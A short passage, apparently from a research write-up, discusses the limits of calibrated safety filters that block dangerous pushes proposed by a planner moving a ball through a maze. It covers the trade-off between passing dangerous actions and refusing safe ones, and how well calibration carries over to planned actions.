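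The results come from one maze and one planner, and refusing an action had little downside because the ball could brake instead. A stricter target also made the filters refuse far more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues allowed only 0.2% of dangerous actions through, even the best filter refused 28.0% of the safe ones.

The thresholds came from random pushes, whereas a planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal. The 2% limit holds only if the dangerous actions that the planner proposes resemble the ones used for calibration, and extending it to planned actions is future work. A model of the calibration data could help, because the limit may not apply to a proposed action that the model rates as very improbable.
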